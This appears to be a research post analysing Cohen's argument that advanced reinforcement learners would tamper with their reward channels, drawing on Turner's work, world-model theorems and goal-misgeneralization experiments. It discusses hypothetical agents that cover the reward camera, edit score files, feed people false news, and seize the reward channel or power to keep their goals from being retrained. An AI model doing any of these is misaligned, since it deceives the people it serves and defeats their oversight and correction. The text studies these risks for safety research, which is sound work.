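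It is also less clear where the chain begins. *The Pointers Problem* points out that people care about parts of the world they will never see, such as the happiness of people they will never meet, but their satisfaction depends on what they believe about those things. An agent that fed a person cheerful false news would raise their satisfaction, and the reward, without improving anything they care about. Satisfaction is therefore itself a kind of report, which allows a further hypothesis that reward equals how well the world matches what the person cares about. False news would refute that hypothesis just as the piece of paper refutes the distal hypothesis about the box.

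Cohen is fairly relaxed about this gap. He expects that keeping a person satisfied, while not quite what people want, would at least require a pretty good world. He also sees an advantage in the distal hypothesis about the typist. An agent convinced that reward follows the box's number might seek power to make sure the world stays good. For an agent trying to satisfy the typist, seizing power could defeat the purpose, because the typist might not be satisfied with being taken over. But this restrains the agent only if the typist would find out, and a capable agent that can invent cheerful news might be able to hide much else.

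### Misspecified rewards and misgeneralized goals

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a formal account of a badly specified reward. The true reward function $r^*$ expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, but the agent doesn't know it and optimizes a proxy $\hat r$ instead. Designers often build the proxy by collecting people's choices between pairs of short sequences of events, training a neural network to predict those choices, and inferring a reward function from the network. Both $r^*$ and $\hat r$ are functions of the outcome, and the danger comes from the difference between them.

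If the box displayed economic output, an agent might raise the number by ruining something else that people value. The box, the camera and the memory cell would all have the same number, but the designers would still be unhappy. Cohen said that showing the agent economic output was probably strictly worse than showing it how good the world is, because people don't care only about output. A display that showed perfectly how good the world is would avoid this problem, but the agent could run the paper test on it just as well.

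In philosophy, Garson separates the problem of distal content from disputes about which property a representation picks out. People who agree that a toad's brain cells respond to the worm itself, not its image, may still disagree about whether the cells represent a worm, an edible snack or a small elongated moving object. A misspecified reward roughly resembles the dispute about properties, since it tracks the wrong feature of the world.

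Cohen objects to the phrase "specification gaming", but one could reply that the designers did misspecify the reward, because they specified "the number the camera sees" without noticing. The argument doesn't rule this out. However, the same description would apply to every physical reward channel, so it wouldn't help designers work out what to write instead.

Goal misgeneralization looks more similar because it also starts with hypotheses that fit the same past. In the interviewers' example, a video-game character earns reward for reaching a star, which is at the right edge of the screen in every training level. The agent may learn to go right. If it does, it will run the wrong way when the star is on the left in a new level.

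Cohen regards this as a failure to form and test hypotheses well. A better agent would try whichever goal seemed more plausible and change course as soon as it saw how much reward that brought. Continued reward would then teach it to go to the star, as the designers wanted. With the box and the camera, the same testing leads the agent away from what the designers wanted, because the agent that tests its hypotheses most carefully is the one that discovers that the paper can bring it reward.

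His answer assumes that the agent still receives reward in the new level. Cohen suspected that in some of the published experiments it doesn't, in which case the agent can't find out that it guessed wrong. He took this as a reason to expect agents that receive no reward after deployment to be of limited use for some purposes.

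## Must the agent model its reward and act to get it?

The agent that holds up the paper does so because it has considered where its reward comes from. Premise 1 is the reason to expect this of an advanced agent, but people easily confuse three claims: that an agent can work out what produces its reward, that it does work this out, and that it chooses its actions for the sake of the reward. A bank clerk can understand how the bank's computer stores balances, and may have noticed how to alter them, without wanting to alter any.

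An agent can also chase reward without understanding it, as Everitt and colleagues' Q-learning program did on the tile with the false reward.

The 2022 argument requires the agent to actually consider the proximal hypothesis, that its reward depends on what the camera sees. An agent that could form this hypothesis but never did would have nothing to test. The agent must also act to get reward. Otherwise, it would learn from the paper test that the hypothesis is correct and then return to its task.

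The ideal agent models its reward and acts to get it by construction, because its formula ranks plans by predicted reward. The dispute is about agents whose rule for choosing actions nobody wrote down. When developers use rewards to train a neural network, the network learns whatever way of choosing actions the training favoured, and the developers may not know what that is.

### What Premise 1 covers

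In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that to be competent above a certain level, an agent has to "hypothesize well about the origin of the reward". He exempts some narrow tasks, which a system could probably do well without reasoning explicitly about what it ought to be doing.

The version of the premise that Cohen posted on a forum is about hypotheses on "the dynamics of the unknown environment" and doesn't mention reward. One commenter accepted it but objected that it leaves open which goals drive the agent. Cohen replied that, under the premise, the agent *will* form such hypotheses, not just be able to, and that the environment's dynamics include how it gives out reward. He conceded that his wording hadn't made this clear, and said he regretted it.

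Cohen intends Premise 1 to mean that the agent actually models its reward, not just that it can. The commenter replied that an agent could do all of this modelling and still pursue something other than reward.

### Reward as a change to the network

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the main argument for that possibility. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward and no pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. Such an agent does not need to represent reward explicitly. Many people expect very capable trained agents to be reward optimizers, but Turner strongly disagrees.

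Turner's reason is that during training, reward strengthens whatever computation in the network led to it, making the network more likely to do something similar next time. The network may never receive the reward value as an input. He suggests replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater". If thoughts about pizza led to the rewarded actions, training strengthens those thoughts, and the agent may come to want pizza. Similarly, evolution favoured people who reproduced, but not everyone aims to reproduce.

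One of the algorithms Turner has in mind is REINFORCE. For a single step, its update is:

$$
\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \alpha\, r\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\log \pi_\theta(a)
$$

Here $\theta$ is an adjustable number inside the network, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

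Suppose a network can work honestly for a reward of 0.7 or cover the camera for a reward of 1, and it currently covers the camera once in a thousand steps. Let $\theta$ be the log odds of covering, and let the learning rate $\alpha$ be 1. After an honest step, $\theta$ falls by 0.7 × 0.001, which lowers the odds of covering by 0.07 per cent. After a step in which the network covers the camera, $\theta$ rises by 0.999, which makes the odds about 2.7 times as high.

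The reward for covering the camera affects the network only after it has covered the camera. Until then, honest work keeps making covering slightly less likely. Cohen's planner, by contrast, can predict a reward of 1 from covering the camera without ever having done it. Averaged over many steps, the update does favour covering, so a network that keeps trying actions at random will probably find it eventually. But nothing in the procedure makes the network compare rewards or want them.

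Turner added a note in September 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and a widely used relative, PPO. Model-free algorithms adjust the agent's choices directly, without building a model to predict the results of each action. Cohen's agent plans with such a model, so given the scope Turner states, his objection doesn't apply to it. A program written to predict the reward of each plan and carry out the one with the highest prediction is optimizing reward.

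People disagree about how many real systems fall on each side. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, reports that the writer Gwern had disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The question asks for proofs or, failing that, experiments that would settle which algorithms this is true of.

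Part of the disagreement comes from using "target" for two different things. REINFORCE is a procedure for raising expected reward, so reward is the target of the *algorithm*. Turner's claim is about the network the algorithm produces. That network may well learn to plan, since planning helps with many tasks, and it could then plan to get reward, pizza or something else that correlated with reward during training.

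### The monk who declines the drug

The forum commenter used the example of a monk to show that an agent can know something would be rewarding without wanting it. The monk can work out that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation he has experienced. He declines it because he also foresees that taking it would turn his goals towards the drug and away from things he now cares about, such as seeing other people smile.

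The monk satisfies Premise 1 as Cohen clarified it, because he has a correct hypothesis about what produces the feeling of reward. He could even satisfy Premise 2. He plans well and would make sacrifices for information that helped him reach his goals, but he would consider trying the drug a bad experiment because it might change the person who has to act on the result.

An artificial agent could be in the same position during training. If it cared about the state of the world and understood how REINFORCE works, it could foresee that covering the camera once would make it much more likely to do so again. By never covering the camera, it would keep its goals as they were, and each step it took with the camera uncovered would make covering it even less likely.

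The example shows that this combination of knowledge and goals is possible, but not that training on reward tends to produce it. The monk had his goals before anyone offered him the drug. A network that starts with random settings has no goals, and if it tries covering the camera before it cares about anything else, it won't have the monk's reason to refrain.

### Many new video games

In his main reply, Cohen describes an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. He says that to do well, the agent has to use the first few runs of each game to guess what might earn reward, test those guesses, and then do whatever worked in the remaining runs.

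Suppose each game contains a star, a coin, a key and a door, and only one of them, with equal probability, gives a reward of 1 each run the agent reaches it. An agent that always heads for the star earns 12.5 on average over 50 runs of a game. An agent that tries the objects in turn until one gives the reward, and then sticks with it, wastes 1.5 runs on average and earns 48.5. No fixed habit can match that, because the rewarded object changes from game to game. The agent has to treat something it observes as evidence of which object is rewarded.

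Cohen thinks this holds whether developers write the hypothesis-testing into the program or mutate programs at random and keep whichever earns the most reward. The second method would still produce a program that reasons during play about what it needs to accomplish. One of the interviewers compared this to asking a person to play an unfamiliar game like the best reinforcement learner they can imagine. The person would naturally start by testing what earns reward. Past experience also helps, since a player who has seen many games may guess at once that the shiny round yellow thing is a coin.

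This is a persuasive argument that a versatile agent must learn what earns reward while it acts. But "the origin of reward" can mean the object in the game that earns reward or the machinery that delivers it. An agent could find the key in every game without considering that the game runs on a computer. Cohen says much the same about chess, where he expects an agent to take for granted that winning earns reward. An agent can form the proximal hypothesis only when its work requires it to understand things like cameras and computers. Many economically useful jobs might well require that.

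Cohen also thinks an agent is unlikely to far surpass people at getting reward without trying to get it. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, had pointed to humans as an example of how an agent might do this. People pursue high scores deliberately, and the commenter who defended Pope noted that their reasons may be that they like games, are competitive or have a strange obsession with virtual points.

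Cohen doubted that we can learn much about reinforcement learners from people. He read Turner and Pope as assuming that the brain starts out random and learns only from reward, which would leave no other source of goals, and he noted that the words "innate" and "instinct" never appear in their account. The commenter called this a clear misunderstanding. In their account, the brain also learns by prediction and has reward circuits that are hard-wired by the genome. With that correction, people remain an example of creatures that learn from reward and don't all spend their lives stimulating the circuits that supply it. However, they acquired their goals through several kinds of learning, in addition to whatever the genome supplied, so they are weak evidence about a network that developers train on a single number.

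### Does the deeper motive matter?

Cohen's third reply is that the argument doesn't depend on why the agent pursues reward. If an agent works out from its rewards what success means in each game and then pursues that success, whatever its underlying reason, he thinks it is already deliberately optimizing reward and satisfies Premises 1 to 4. He compares this to predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House. Even without knowing Snowden's deep reason for trying, one can predict that he would probably be caught and jailed for a long time.

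That seems right as long as the behaviour is the same. The commenter answered that it differs, because someone who plays to win doesn't want a high score that comes from cheating. This player behaves like a reward maximizer only if "reward" means the reward they would have received without cheating.

The difference may hardly show up in training. Suppose that in one game out of a thousand the score sits in a file that the agent can edit, and that this game is so hard that an honest player wins only 25 of the 50 runs and earns 25. A reward maximizer edits the file and earns nearly 50. The two earn the same in the other 999 games, so across all thousand the honest player averages about 0.025 less per game, out of roughly 48.5. If none of the training games has such a file, the two earn exactly the same.

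The ambiguity in the example of the box and the camera also arises when an agent is trained. Neither the developers nor the training algorithm can use past rewards to distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues victory in the game, because the two behave differently only when cheating becomes possible.

Another critic in the same discussion objected to Cohen's claim that a policy can succeed only if it entertains different models of where reward comes from and then picks actions to maximize predicted reward. The critic called this an additional and uncompelling assumption, arguing that by Cohen's own account, a sufficiently capable reward maximizer takes over the scoring instead of playing the games well, so a competent agent that simply likes winning would play better. Cohen responded that he had added no assumption and was only using the words "entertain" and "to" (as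 in "picks actions to maximize") in their ordinary sense, but the critic thought the claim went beyond their ordinary meaning.

The critic's argument is stronger, because "successful" has two meanings here. If the most successful agent is the one that gets as much reward as possible in every situation, including those where it can reach the score file, then it does edit the file, but this follows almost directly from the definition. If "successful" means highly capable, the honest player is a counterexample. Cohen could still argue that training tends to produce the first kind of agent, but he would need to show why.

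The commenter also argued that a competent agent learns from its observations how to achieve what it already values, but doesn't infer its values from them. This can fit the video-game example. An agent whose fixed end is to win each game as its makers intended would still have to learn what they intended, and it could use reward as evidence. It would test the star and the key just as Cohen describes. But if it edited the score file, it would treat the resulting 50 as evidence about the file, not about the makers' intentions. Everitt and colleagues' CR agent reasons this way, and the game-playing agent would share its difficulty in telling which readings to distrust.

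The six premises are therefore incomplete if applied to trained networks, because they don't include the assumption that the agent's plans aim at the reward it will receive. In Cohen's set-up, the term "reinforcement learner" implies this assumption. It is true of a program written to maximize predicted reward, but for other systems it is a further premise that needs its own evidence, such as the behaviour of trained models.

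### Taking the channel to protect other goals

An agent with the monk's attitude may still be harmful. Turner's essay quotes Pope as saying that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to stop anyone from changing its values in a way it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. For this reason, the forum commenter doubted that the two sides disagreed about whether advanced agents would interfere with their reward.

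They agree on that outcome for different reasons. Pope's agent knows that reward changes it and takes control of the reward channel to prevent the change. The agent can be quite sure where its reward comes from, so Pope's argument doesn't require ambiguity between the two hypotheses or an experiment to resolve it, and it doesn't use Premises 3 and 4. It does require the agent to have a goal that further training might alter, to foresee that change, and to care about what it will do afterwards.

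The two agents would also use the channel differently. In the REINFORCE example, a constant reward for both actions leaves $\theta$ unchanged on average, because rare large increases balance frequent small decreases. An agent that wanted to keep its goals could therefore hold the reward at 0.3 just as well as at 1. Holding it at 0 would be best, because every update would then be zero, but for Cohen's agent a constant 0 would be the worst possible result.

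Developers could remove the motive Pope describes by ending training before they put the agent to work, because the channel could then no longer change its goals. Until then, the agent might reasonably resist. Whether it would compete with people for energy and resources depends on its goals. Cohen's strong conclusion requires that the agent always need to protect its reward signal, and Pope's remark doesn't establish that need.

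### Must a capable agent have a world-model?

Premise 1 also assumes that capable agents understand their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is given a goal rather than a reward. The goal may be to reach a certain state, to complete a sequence of such sub-goals, or to complete any one of several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

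Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most:

$$
\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

If a transition happens half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 at depth 10,001.

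The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 35 per cent of the time. One goal is to press a red button and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pulls. The other is to press a blue button and then have it open more than $k$ times. The first button the agent presses shows which result it treats as more likely. A perfect agent presses blue when $k$ is 2, because the door has a 0.74 probability of opening more than twice, and red when $k$ is 3, because the door has a 0.51 probability of opening at most three times. An observer can infer from the switch between 2 and 3 that the door opens roughly 30 per cent of the time. More pulls make the estimate more accurate.

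Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct an optimal agent of this kind whose choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent could still have a world-model, but its success wouldn't prove that it had one. This limit on the theorem fits the 2022 argument, which also concerns agents with a long horizon.

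### Whether the model includes the reward channel

The world-model that the theorem implies includes the reward channel only if the channel is part of the environment's state and the agent is good at goals that involve it. Suppose the state consists of the number on the magic box and the number the camera records. An agent that can reliably make the camera record 0.90 while the box shows 0.47 must have learned how the sheet of paper affects what the camera records. But anyone who requires that skill has already assumed that the agent is good at manipulating the camera. If the state consists only of the number on the box, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent models the camera.

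Richens and colleagues' proof needs only a small subset of the goals, but the goals that reveal a particular transition are about that transition, so competence at other goals doesn't show that the agent knows it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that in a world much larger than the agent, guaranteed competence at every goal is generally unattainable, and competence at a small set of goals certifies knowledge of only some transitions. An agent could therefore be excellent at its job and know little about the wire that carries its reward.

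Three further details of the theorem matter for tampering. First, the agent's model can miss rare events. If a fault in the channel occurs once in a million steps, then at depth 10,001 and with $\delta$ at 0.1 the permitted error is about 15 times the fault's probability, so the agent could treat the fault as impossible. Second, the agent doesn't have to know the causal relation between two things that vary at the same time. It could predict the box's number and the camera's number perfectly without knowing that the first causes the second, although it would know what follows when it holds up the paper. Third, the theorem excludes permanent changes, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other. An agent that people have switched off permanently, or one that has gained lasting control of its reward, is in a state it will never leave, and the 2022 argument leads to such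 states.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. The agent may now choose its actions partly at random, and it may see only an imperfect observation of the state, such as a reading that sometimes fails. The bound becomes looser, and $\delta$ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that when the agent doesn't randomize and sees the full state, much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

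The extension covers agents that see the world through imperfect sensors, as real agents do, but it supports Premise 1 less than it appears to, because the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals still refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. The theorem sets no deadline, so moving at random is an optimal way to reach the goals after the agent's first choice. The agent's knowledge shows only in that first choice, where it picks the more likely of two goals. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false.

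If the goals are about observations instead, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A reward maximizer has this kind of goal, because its goal is to receive certain numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such an agent must model the state of the world behind its reward. This is a problem for Premise 1, the premise that the agent has hypotheses about where its reward comes from. However, an agent that can plan how to take over a camera would surely need to know a lot about the world anyway.

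*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) gives a result closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. If an agent is optimal for just one reward function, an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment would learn exactly $n \log m$ bits about it from seeing the agent's policy, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions. This holds for any reward function under which some states earn more than others.

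With 100 states and four actions, a policy that picks one action for each state can be written in 200 bits. A full description of the environment would need 39,600 separate probabilities. So an agent can collect one kind of reward perfectly while its policy reveals very little about the world.

None of these theorems shows that an agent acts for the sake of reward. Richens and colleagues say that theirs proves a world-model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their general, competent agent pursues whatever goal it is given and never has to infer its goal from reward. However, the theorem assumes that the agent understands the goals it receives, and Cohen's question about where a text instruction would enter the program was about that assumption. Harwood and colleagues do have a reward maximizer, but they define its reward as a fixed function of the state, so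 their calculation includes no uncertainty about where the reward comes from.

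## Which hypothesis the agent finds likelier before testing

Premise 3 is about the agent's initial odds between the distal hypothesis about the box and the proximal hypothesis about the camera. Those odds stay the same until the agent interferes with the reward channel. The premise allows them to favour the distal hypothesis, perhaps by ten to one. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen rules out only an agent that finds the distal hypothesis "way more plausible" from the outset. He adds that the premise can hold or fail for the same agent, depending on its environment and on how people deliver the reward.

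### Counting bits

One way to set odds before seeing any data is to prefer simple hypotheses. To measure simplicity, write each world-model $\nu$ as a computer program, a string of zeros and ones, and let $K(\nu)$ be the number of bits in the shortest program that does the job. The universal prior, which *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* recommends, then gives each world-model the weight

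$$
w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}
$$

Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratio matters here, and for the two hypotheses it is

$$
\frac{w(\nu_D)}{w(\nu_P)} = 2^{\,K(\nu_P)-K(\nu_D)}
$$

If the proximal hypothesis takes 3 more bits to write down than the distal one, the agent initially considers it eight times less likely. With 20 more bits, it is about a million times less likely. The table also shows how many paper tests would make the proximal hypothesis the more likely one, assuming that glitches are independent and each result has a one in a thousand chance of being faked by one.

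| Extra bits for the proximal hypothesis | Starting odds in favour of the distal one | Paper tests needed to reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 2 |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 3 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 11 |

Each test provides about ten bits of evidence, so even very low starting odds for a hypothesis would soon be overcome if the agent ran the tests. The starting odds matter because they affect whether the agent runs any tests.

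The weights of the proximal hypotheses about the camera, the wire, the memory cell and so on add up. Eight such hypotheses, each 3 bits longer than the distal one, together have the same weight as it does. But much longer hypotheses have little combined weight, however many there are. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), all the programs that reproduce the data and are at least $k$ bits longer than the shortest such program have a combined probability of at most a constant times $2^{-k}$.

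### Chess and broader work

Cohen gives a chess-playing agent as an example for which Premise 3 fails. Its distal hypothesis is that it gets reward when it wins. Its proximal hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on that planet that simulates a chess game, and a reward that arrives when the computer judges the game won. The proximal hypothesis also has to include some way, other than winning, for the agent's moves to affect the computer. One of the interviewers found it hard to imagine how the agent could test this. Cohen suggested pawn moves that spell out a message to the people watching, and agreed that it would be tricky.

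Even if the agent already had a description of Earth, picking out one computer from a billion would take about 30 bits, which gives odds of a billion to one. Describing Earth would take far more bits. Cohen concludes that a rational planner would spend no time on the question and would assume that winning earns reward.

Some people would say this agent just wants to win at chess. Cohen thinks this means the same as his own description, that the agent is convinced reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it makes clear that the outcome depends on "an enormous inductive bias", which designers could then try to create or check for.

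The proximal hypothesis is expensive for the chess player because it adds things that the agent has no other use for. Consider instead an agent that maintains a company's security cameras and computers. It can't do the job without predicting what cameras record and how computers process the pictures, so its world-model contains all of this whatever it believes about reward. The length of a complete hypothesis is then roughly

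$$
K(\nu) \;\approx\; K(\text{world}) + K(\text{which quantity is the reward} \mid \text{world})
$$

where the second term is the cost of pointing to one quantity in a world that the agent has already described. If the model keeps track of a million quantities, pointing to any one of them costs about 20 bits. The number on the box costs this much, but so does the number in the camera's picture, and the two costs cancel. One of them might have a slightly shorter description, which would shift the odds by a factor of perhaps 8 or 100, but not by a factor of a billion. As Cohen puts it in the interview, once an agent has to model the world in detail anyway, it is no longer very expensive to represent the proximal hypothesis.

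Premise 3 therefore becomes more plausible as an agent's work becomes broader. Developers could still keep agents in small artificial worlds, but Cohen has argued on a forum that few will want to. He reasons that people set up such worlds today because they have noticed that solving a small, well-defined problem, such as predicting a protein's shape, would be useful outside it. A very advanced agent could find such problems for itself, so its operators would have less reason to confine it to one. He also expects developers to build many agents on top of ready-made world-models. Both are predictions about what developers will find convenient, and a developer worried about Premise 3 could accept the inconvenience.

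### When someone has to describe what is good

Without the magic box, the distal hypothesis has to describe what makes the world good. That description looks far longer than "the number the person types", and if it is, the simplicity prior would favour the proximal hypothesis.

This is only partly right. An agent that believes the proximal hypothesis also needs to know what pleases the person, because it has to predict what number they will type. Suppose the distal hypothesis is that reward equals the person's satisfaction. Both hypotheses then contain the same model of the person, and the proximal one only adds how their satisfaction leads them to type a number on the keyboard. An agent that already understands people and keyboards would again find the two hypotheses about equally long.

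The designers may have had a more ambitious hypothesis in mind, that reward equals how well the world matches what the person cares about. This hypothesis has to describe the person's values separately from their beliefs, and explain why the person typed a number that was too high or too low when misinformed. The keyboard hypothesis needs the person's beliefs to predict those numbers, but it doesn't need to specify how well the world actually matched the person's values. If the ambitious hypothesis is 50 bits longer, it starts at odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against. Premise 3 would then hold by a wide margin, and the agent would pursue the wrong goal even without running an experiment.

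### The choice of description language

The number of bits depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Putting a translator in front of a program converts it from one language to another, so changing the language changes every $K$ by at most the length of the translator. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* treats this as a minor matter, since the translator between reasonable machines is reasonably short. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers the choice a problem only for short data sequences, because predictions stop depending on the machine as the data accumulate.

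That reassurance holds only if the data eventually separate the hypotheses. The box and camera hypotheses predict the same observations in ordinary use, so a 20-bit difference between two languages still changes the odds by a factor of about a million, however long the agent waits. One language might have a short name for displayed numbers and another for camera pixels. Two agents using these languages could have identical experiences for years and still disagree strongly about where their reward comes from.

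*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the problem is general for agents that choose their own actions. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior, so it can stay biased forever. Under one of the paper's specially built priors, an AIXI with a finite lifetime finds all actions equally good. Both sides of the argument about Premise 3 can use this result. A prior can stop an agent from ever running an informative test, which a designer worried about tampering might want. But nobody can appeal to "the" simplicity prior to settle which hypothesis the agent will favour. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that insisting on a natural language, for instance one with a short translator into some reference machine, only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

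*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests a more practical remedy, putting existing knowledge before the data. In the extreme case, the agent starts with all of science, and the choice of machine hardly affects its predictions. The broad agent in Cohen's argument is close to this case. Besides evening out the description lengths, such knowledge would probably give the agent evidence about the hypotheses. An agent that had read about reinforcement learning would know that programs of its kind read their reward from memory, and that covering a similar machine's sensor changes what that machine receives. It could reasonably favour the proximal hypothesis before running its own tests.

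A prior can also penalise hypotheses that take a long time to compute or need a lot of memory, which favours whichever hypothesis models less of the world. This penalty strengthens the chess player's conviction, because simulating a planet takes far more computation than applying the rules of chess. It makes little difference to the agent that maintains cameras, which has to simulate them under either hypothesis. Designers can try to make the dangerous hypothesis need more memory, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter did for an agent that works in a sealed room.

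### A button for false readings

Cohen discussed with his interviewers a button that the designers could press to mark a reading as false. When they press it, the agent's program discards the reward for that step. The button would in effect be an attempt to make Premise 3 fail. The table compares the predictions of the two original hypotheses with those of a longer version of the proximal hypothesis, which adds "as long as nobody is pressing the button". The box displays 0.47 throughout.

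| Situation | Distal hypothesis | Original proximal hypothesis | Longer proximal hypothesis | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, nobody presses | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Paper reads 0.90, designer presses | 0.47 | 0.90 | Any number | No reward |
| Paper reads 0.90, nobody presses | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the longer hypothesis can predict whatever number is easiest to write down, such as 0, because the agent has no reward to compare it with. The situation in the third row never occurs in training if the designers are careful. The agent could create it later by holding up the paper when nobody can reach the button, and the result would refute the distal hypothesis just as it would have without the button.

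The button can help only by making the proximal hypothesis longer. If the new condition adds 10 bits, the hypothesis becomes about a thousand times less likely. One of the interviewers also proposed tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cohen replied that interference was already quite hard, and that the button was meant to obscure the process, not to make it harder to reach.

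Many such changes probably wouldn't add up to the huge handicap Cohen had in mind. Ten buttons on ten devices need not add 100 bits to the proximal hypothesis, because the single condition "while nobody marks the reading as false" covers all of them. If the agent also observes the button's signal, it has to predict when the signal will arrive whichever hypothesis it believes. Cohen is right that the distal rule for reward stays the same, but a complete world-model built on that rule would still need to describe the button. For an agent that already understands buttons and the people who press them, the proximal hypothesis might need only a few extra bits. To succeed, the proposal would need complications that lengthen only the proximal hypothesis and that no short phrase can sum up.

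### What trained networks prefer

A neural network has no list of programs with a weight on each. Its inductive bias depends on its architecture and training, so the only reliable way to identify that bias is to train the network on an ambiguous task and then remove the ambiguity.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the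 level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, which complicates the measurement. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, in which case it had learned nothing about the coin as a goal.

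Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent pursue them. Agents rely more strongly on location in some other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept using the location as a guide until they scattered the cheese over quite a large region.

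These preferences would have been hard to predict from the length of each goal's description in English. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked its way, although "yellow" and "diagonal line" are both short descriptions. Two parts of the same agent can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic had learned to value the end wall. It gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right, and when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, it kept going through the wall in all 114 cases.

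*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few awkward levels may not be enough. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising worst-case regret instead, where regret is the agent's shortfall from the best policy. That shortfall is large on the awkward level, however rare the level is. With idealised training, this method provably prevents the failure, unlike maximising average reward. With current methods, it prevented more failures than ordinary training, but not all of them.

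None of these experiments gave a network a choice between an outcome and the signal that reports it, so they are only indirect evidence about Premise 3. They do show that a network trained with the correct reward may adopt a different goal that fits equally well, so designers can't assume that an agent will favor the distal hypothesis by default.

The remedy also works differently for the box and camera than for the coin. Moving the coin helps because the reward moves with it. If designers put paper in front of the camera in 2 per cent of training episodes and based the reward on whatever the camera saw, they would train the network to optimize what the camera sees. In a simulation, they would know the number on the box and could base the reward on that instead, and the network might well learn to ignore the paper. But the reward would then follow the simulator's calculation of the box's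 number, and an agent that could affect that calculation would face the same ambiguity between the number and the calculation.

### Whether misplaced certainty limits an agent

Cohen attributes goal misgeneralization to poor hypothesis testing. He expects that being convinced of one of several indistinguishable hypotheses will make an agent less capable. If he is right, both goal misgeneralization and certainty in the distal hypothesis should become rarer as agents improve.

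The CoinRun agents fit his description. Their networks had no memory of earlier frames and did no further learning in the test levels, so they could not notice that running past the coin earned nothing. But the 2023 experiment also included an agent that kept learning in the new levels without information about reward, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. An agent can apparently correct this kind of mistake without seeing its reward, as long as it keeps learning.

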